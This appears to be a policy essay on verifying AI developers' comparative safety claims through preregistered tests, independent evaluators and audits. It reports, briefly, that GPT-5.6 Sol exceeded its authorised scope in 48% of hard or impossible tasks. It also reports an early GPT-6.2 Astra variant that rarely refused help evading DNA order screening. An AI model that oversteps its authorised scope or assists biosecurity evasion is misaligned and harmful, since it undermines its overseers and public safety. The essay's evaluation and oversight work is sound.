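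In the biological exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but a reader can't tell whether a 4 or an 8 would have changed Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2.

The dispute over AI research is sharper. In September, Anthropic judged that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. If the threshold is a factor of 2, METR's central estimate is just below it and its upper estimate is well above it. Anthropic could have avoided part of this argument by deciding beforehand which estimate would count.

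California's law may even give companies a reason to stay vague, because a company is less likely to break a commitment that nobody can measure. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### A minimum report for a comparison

A developer claiming that one model is better, safer or no riskier than another could cover the essentials in eight lines. As a trial, the last column fills them in for a claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, using only the passage where OpenAI makes the claim. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

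| Line | What the developer should state | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The ability, behaviour or risk that the claim concerns | Going beyond an authorised target during a hard or impossible task |
| Baseline | The state of affairs from which the change is counted | The earlier model's behaviour; no baseline for overall risk |
| Comparator | The other model and the exact version of both | GPT-5.6 Sol; **versions missing** |
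| Conditions | Harness, budget, prompts and safeguards for both models | No production safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol; **the rest missing** |
| Sample | Number of tasks, runs or people, and how the developer chose them | **Missing** |
| Difference | The size of the difference and its interval | 48 percentage points; **interval missing** |
| Tests left out | Other tests of the same question, including unfavourable ones | **Missing**; OpenAI calls this "one way" that it tests alignment |
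| Refutation | The result that would have made the developer drop the claim | **Missing** |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Even with only 25 independent runs per model, the result would be 12 violations against none. If the models were equally likely to go out of scope, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

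The sample size matters much more for the figure of 0%. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with that result is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The limit is 11% for 25 runs, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. A customer who plans to give the model thousands of tasks needs to know which of these applies.

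The most serious omission is whether each model had production safeguards, which OpenAI could state in a few words. If GPT-6 Astra had them and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, the safeguards may account for much of the improvement, as they did when Anthropic added them to Mythos 5 in its sandbox test. If neither model had them, the result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaves better on these tasks.

A short summary like this would also help people who read the full cards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he skips material that looks as expected and concentrates on what is new. With eight lines for each main claim, readers could find a changed condition or a missing comparator without searching hundreds of pages.

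### Registering tests before the results

A developer can fill in all eight lines and still mislead readers if it writes them after seeing the scores. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). If a developer compared two equally good models on that many benchmarks at the usual 5% significance level, the new model would come out significantly ahead on about five by chance, and the developer could present those five in its announcement.

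Registration makes this kind of selection visible. Before testing, the developer would record which tests it planned to run, on which models, under what conditions and how many times. It would also name the main outcome, the method of analysis and the result that would change its decision. Afterwards it would report every planned test and explain any departure from the plan. In the drug trials that Oostrom studied, sponsor bias shrank after journals began to require registration, which may be part of the reason.

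AI developers would need stricter registration deadlines than drug companies. A drug trial takes months or years, and a company that registers it before enrolling patients can't know the result. A benchmark may take only hours, so a developer could run it, see a good score and register it the next day. To prevent this, developers would have to register a benchmark before creating the first snapshot they might release, and disclose any results from earlier snapshots.

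If a plan is too sensitive to publish in advance, a developer could instead publish a hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. When the developer later released the plan, readers could recompute the hash to check that the text hadn't changed. But the developer could still prepare ten plans and reveal only the one that fits its results. To prevent this, an outside body would have to hold the plans, or the developer would have to number them publicly and account for each one.

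Developers should still be free to change their minds, as Anthropic did about its mark in the virology protocol trial, but a dated amendment would show whether they did so before seeing the results. Anthropic's August risk report already has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Testers should also follow up surprising results, as long as they label the analysis as unplanned.

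STREAM's criteria include a simpler form of registration, in which developers use the report to predict how models will perform in the near future. If a developer published such a prediction with each model, readers could check it against the next model, which would make claims about step changes much easier to judge.

### Fast releases

Developers may object that new models follow each other too quickly to leave time for all this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on that model on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as the company's strongest.

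A developer that keeps the same question, baseline, harness and analysis from one release to the next mainly needs to update the versions, sample and results in its minimum report. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template and argue that a common standard would save time for teams in a hurry, because they would know what to report.

Useful outside tests can also be quick. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology. It also found that one early variant, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening.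 OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

A report written quickly may describe a model that differs from the one released. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, but that judgement dates from 23 September and concerns an early snapshot, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. A dated, provisional report is still better than no report if the developer can withdraw the model when later tests go badly.

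That option doesn't exist for open-weight models, so Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability thresholds for triggering further action on them. Developers of these models should complete the whole report before release, including a systematic comparison with other models, which most open-weight evaluations still lack.

### Dangerous details

Publishing some results could help attackers, so under STREAM developers can leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from it in the report. That statement should make clear who controlled its wording. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this well in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, that it made no redactions,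 and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

Most items in the minimum report pose little risk. An attacker learns almost nothing about making a weapon from the number of runs, the name of the earlier model or the width of an interval. Sample questions and successful answers are much riskier. The score can also be a problem, since criminals may learn from it which model is most useful to them. Removing technical details doesn't solve that problem, but delaying publication sometimes can. For example, SecureBio published its finding about missing refusals on 2 December, after OpenAI had supplied the updated variant.

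### Tests that become too easy

Saturation is the best argument against fixing a set of tests for years. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In June, much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity came from ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%.

Developers can replace such tests without losing the comparison if they run both the old and new tests for at least one release. Suppose two models score 98% and 99% on the old test, but 40% and 60% on its replacement. The new scores show a difference that was barely visible on the old test, and the 60% becomes the baseline for judging the next model. OpenAI did something similar in September when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the card.

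The developer should decide in advance when to retire a test, for example once two models score within a stated distance of the highest achievable score. Otherwise it could keep an easy test while the scores look reassuring and drop a hard one after a bad result. If no replacement is ready, the developer can still report the saturated score, but only as evidence of what the model can do.

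## How independent verification could work

Even a complete model report requires readers to trust the developer that wrote it. Outside evaluators can reduce the need for that trust, but they may be independent in only some respects.

### The parts of independence

Independence depends on who pays, who chooses the tests and the earlier model used for comparison, who controls access to the new model, who analyses the results and who may publish them.

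An evaluator with only one client may soften a bad finding to keep the contract. Whoever chooses the comparator can largely determine the result in advance, as the trials that used excessive doses of haloperidol as the comparator showed. Access covers which snapshot of the model the evaluator gets, which safeguards it has, how long the evaluator can test it and how much computing power is available. Whoever analyses the data chooses the statistical method, and in OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, whether the effect was significant depended on that choice. If someone other than the evaluator controls publication, publication bias can arise even if the evaluator did everything else alone.

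A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which honest evaluator's result to publish. Suppose it hires three evaluators, who each measure the new model's lead with a random error of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the best result, that result will exceed the true lead by about 2.5 points on average.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers most of these parts for evaluators who work inside an AI company. Under its conditions, no AI company should own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. Companies should embed evaluators from several organisations, protect them from retaliation and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, with redactions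 only for a limited time and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

The letter doesn't forbid companies from paying their evaluators or say what a new model should be compared with. Its signatories include Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and leaders of several organisations that test models. Some of them would gain work if companies accepted the conditions, though that doesn't make the conditions wrong.

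### From rereading a card to auditing the records

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in several ways. The table lists them in order of how much access they need.

| Form of checking | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the system card | Missing comparators and thresholds that no result could meet | Anything the developer left out |
| Rerunning public tests after release | Scores that nobody else can reproduce | Private tests and versions without safeguards |
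| Running new, private tests after release | Scores that depend on leaked answers | Versions without safeguards |
| Testing before release | Dangers that the developer can still fix | Changes made after the tested snapshot |
| Working inside the company | Problems in training, monitoring and internal use | Whatever the company withholds |
| Auditing the developer's records | Tests that the developer ran but didn't report | Work that nobody recorded |

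Rereading a report takes little effort and can still reveal serious faults. A reader could calculate that one of Anthropic's criteria for Claude Opus 4 required an average mark of 125%. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a public test, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured a score about 10 points below the one Anthropic had reported. Outsiders have to keep making their tests harder, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models and reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

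Only an audit of the records deals directly with selective publication, which is probably the main cause of sponsor bias in drug trials. An auditor could compare the tests listed in a system card with computer logs of the tests that were run, to find any that were left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of whole companies, with "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

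Evaluators with more access to a model usually have less freedom to publish what they find. Anyone who reruns a public test can publish the result without asking the developer, but an evaluator working inside the company has signed an agreement that may limit what they can publish. A developer that wants people to believe its claims therefore needs both kinds of checking.

Open-weight models are an exception. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers with direct access to the parameters can check whether these models behave as their developers claim. But by the time they find a problem, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

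### Outside testing of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how outside testers can be independent in some ways but not others. Anthropic gave the model to METR, Epoch AI, government organisations and other partners before release. Some of these partners could choose their own tests, but Anthropic decided which version they received and when.

In one test, an early snapshot of the new model had to rediscover the insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four of the five, and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement the same four. The researchers who built the task also read the model's work and considered it a significant step up.

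Direct comparisons with an earlier model on a problem whose solution was not public are rare and valuable, but this one covers only a single task. If the two models were equally good and the insights were independent, the new model would do at least this well relative to the old one about 26% of the time.

The new model was "severely time constrained" in this work, so Anthropic called the results a lower bound on its performance. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the two-insight gap a lower bound on the improvement over Opus 4.6, because more time might have helped that model too. Anthropic didn't report in the card how much time Opus 4.6 had.

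The early snapshot and the limits on testing also affected the cybersecurity results. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, and it failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic wrote that this failure put a limit on how large the improvement could be. A later snapshot completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation, which was probably the same one. An outside test of an early version can therefore make a release look less dangerous than it is, even if the tester is entirely independent.

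### Six arrangements compared

By late 2026, developers had agreed to several kinds of outside checking.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Models before and after release, if developers agree | The institute publishes reports |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre | Models before and after release, if developers agree | The centre publishes some reports |
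| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Mostly released models | Epoch AI publishes its scores |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, on four agreed claims | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo publishes, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company, for its rival's models | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Each company published its own findings |

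The two government bodies don't depend on fees from developers, but they may need developers' goodwill to get access to models. The British institute could test successive snapshots of Mythos Preview because Anthropic provided them. Governments also have their own interests, such as the success of domestic companies.

Epoch AI has the most freedom when it tests released models, but OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows that a tester can have other ties to a developer.

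In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each applied its own alignment tests to the other's models. Neither company could choose which tests it would face. A competitor has a good reason to look for faults, but also a reason to find unimportant ones. Because the tests differed, the exercise couldn't show how far each company favoured its own models on the same task. Repeating the same tests on each new generation would help with that, and would also show how models changed from one generation to the next.

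The arrangement between METR and Anthropic goes much further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

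The first major result shows how much redactions matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might have reached a different conclusion.

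In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

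The comparison with bank supervisors does fail on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR can publish unwelcome findings, at least while Anthropic tolerates them. After Gyges wrote in September, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which was awkward for Anthropic because it had just denied a sustained doubling.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the access well short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose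 the refusal.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest of its kind, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, the fourth partner after Apollo, METR and Transluce, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but Mowshowitz is right that it looks more like contract work than verification.

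### What laws and agreements require

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

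The companies later agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish.

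The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), outsiders assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If its monitoring worked, a company could pass such an audit while wrongly claiming that its new model is no riskier than the last.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to leave the main risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and might benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does have these gaps.

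The US government may also examine models itself. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's advice on a June 2026 executive order, suggests that developers consider planning for up to 30 days of government access. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days, but the president delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

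California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

The European Union goes further by requiring developers that follow its code of practice to arrange independent external evaluations, unless a model is similarly safe to a reference model or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model.

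None of these rules requires every developer to compare a new model with an earlier one. The EU code comes closest, because a developer that wants to be exempt from an independent check must compare its model with a reference model. No independent party has to carry out that comparison.

### A protocol for comparing two models

An outside evaluator could test a claim about a new model and its predecessor in seven steps.

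1. The evaluator registers the question, the main outcome, the analysis and the result that would refute the claim. An outside body stores the plan before the developer creates a snapshot that it might release.
2. The developer freezes the predecessor, together with its harness, prompts and safeguards, and gives the evaluator access to both models. It records a hash of each model's parameters so that an auditor can later check that the tested version was the released one.
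3. The evaluator writes new test questions and shows them to neither the developer nor the models.
4. The evaluator runs both models in the same week, in random order and with the same budget. Each model also gets a second run in the harness that suits it best.
5. Graders receive the answers without the models' names and in a uniform format.
6. An analyst follows the registered plan. The developer has a fixed period, such as a week, to point out factual errors and request redactions.
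7. The evaluator publishes every planned result, with the number of runs, the intervals and a list of what it withheld. A government institute receives the sensitive details.

If the models run on the developer's computers during the third step, the developer can read the questions in its logs and could train later models on them. The evaluator can use separate hardware or a contract that forbids keeping logs, but writing new questions for each comparison is safest. Scores from different years then aren't directly comparable, but this matters little because the evaluator also tests the predecessor on each new set.

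The number of questions depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on a share q of the questions and the test should detect a difference of d,

n = (z_a + z_b)² (q − d²) / d²

With disagreement on 15% of the questions and a difference of 5 percentage points,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460

The same test can support a claim of no increase in a dangerous ability. If the two scores were equal, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase would be 3 points. Whether that is small enough is decided in the first step.

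Evaluators can also check the protocol while using it. They could run the predecessor twice under two different labels, much as researchers did on Chatbot Arena. If the two scores differ by 3 points, a 3-point lead for the new model is weak evidence of improvement. They could also ask the graders to guess which model wrote each answer. More than about 57% correct out of 200 guesses would suggest that the graders can recognise the models.

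Test questions alone don't measure uplift, so verifying claims about help with weapons also requires human participants. Verifiers would randomly assign each participant to one of the two models, using the same interface for both and not revealing which model it was. By the earlier calculation, 27 biologists per group would be enough to detect a difference of 2.3 critical failures in a virology protocol, if the standard deviation is 3.

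### Time and cost

The estimate below uses $150 an hour for all work, the rate METR paid programmers in its first trial. The hours per question and per protocol, and the price of $10 per attempt, are assumptions.

| Part | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions | 460 questions, 3 hours each to write and check | $207,000 |
| Model runs | 2 models, 4 attempts at each question | $37,000 |
| Human trial | 54 biologists, 16 hours each | $130,000 |
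| Blind grading | 54 protocols, 2 graders, 4 hours each | $65,000 |
| Evaluator's staff | 6 people for 6 weeks | $216,000 |
| Total | | $655,000 |

This is about a third of the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. It buys much weaker evidence about practical skill, because participants do no laboratory work. Without the human trial and its grading, the cost falls to $460,000, most of which pays for questions and staff rather than computing.

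The evaluator can do most of the work while the developer is still training the model, including writing questions, recruiting biologists and training graders. Running the tests might then take a week, grading another week, and corrections and redactions a third. SecureBio needed 18 days from receiving GPT-6.2 Astra to deliver its final report, so three weeks is ambitious but possible. That schedule would also fit within the 30 days of government access that Skadden described.

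If the developer changes the model during those weeks, the evaluator should rerun a random sample of the questions on the final version. A sample can reveal a large change, such as a new safeguard that blocks most answers, but it could easily miss a score change of a few points.

### Secrecy and delay

Developers have good reason to protect information that could help competitors, as well as details that could help criminals. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions might allow this, because they permit redactions that protect intellectual property, but only for a limited time.

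Secrecy is a smaller problem when comparing two models than when investigating how a company does its research. Competitors could copy almost nothing from two scores, an interval and the number of disagreements. Anthropic's explanation for the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities, by contrast, relied on research secrets. The company gave outside reviewers more detail, but the card's section on external testing doesn't report whether they agreed, even though a one-sentence verdict would have revealed no secrets.

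When a developer and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, neither is neutral, so a third party with access to the redacted and unredacted versions could decide. The evaluator could also state how much each conclusion depends on material readers can't see, as METR already does.

A three-week delay is serious for a company that releases a model about every three weeks, but not every release needs the full protocol. A smaller model from an established family could go through only the automated part, or neither part if its developer makes no comparative claim. The human trial makes sense when a model comes close to a risk threshold, or when its developer claims a step change or relies on similarity to an older model to justify lighter safeguards.

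A developer could also release the model to a limited group while the test continues, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That doesn't work for open weights, because any recipient could publish them.

### Scarce experts

Few people can test frontier models well, and the same organisations appear repeatedly. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models from both. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticised for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Evaluators with such ties may exaggerate dangers, while those who hope for a job at an AI company may play them down.

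Hiring several evaluators helps less if they think alike. Suppose that each one's estimate has an error of standard deviation s, and that any two evaluators' errors have a correlation r. The average of k estimates then has an error of

s × √(r + (1 − r) / k)

Averaging the results of three evaluators whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the error to 58% of a single evaluator's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 82%, and even a hundred such evaluators wouldn't bring it below 71%. Adding a second evaluator from a different background can therefore reduce the error more than adding several who share the first one's background.

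Desai suggests combining technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with professional auditors, who routinely check records and controls. That would also ease the shortage, since an auditor needn't know virology to check whether a developer reported all its registered tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests matter as well as access. If an evaluator publishes its method in enough detail, others can repeat the test on released models, and readers have less need to know about the evaluator's personal ties.

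### Paying the evaluator

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. An unpaid evaluator meets the second condition, and METR worked unpaid on Mythos 5.2. But then someone else has to fund the work, and donors may have their own views about AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay and on alternatives.

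The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for a random group of plants. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other people repeated some of their measurements.

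Auditors under the old system reported many plants as just within the limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that the same profession can report much more honestly under different rules, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pooled payment contributed.

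AI developers could pay into a similar pool, which would assign a qualified evaluator to each comparison. At $655,000 each, 20 full comparisons a year would cost about $13 million, an eighth of the credits Anthropic offered its cybersecurity partners in the spring. The pool could also pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the comparisons. An evaluator that skewed its results in five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

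Random assignment works less well when only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger. Developers might also come to control the pool they finance, a problem public agencies have handled by separating payment from judgement. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they can't choose their reviewers or take their applications to a more lenient agency. American national banks also pay for their own federal supervision.

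The companies that signed the accord are to hire their auditors themselves by the end of December. They could still adopt part of the Gujarat system by fixing the fee in advance, letting an outside body choose the auditor from qualified candidates, and publishing the contract.
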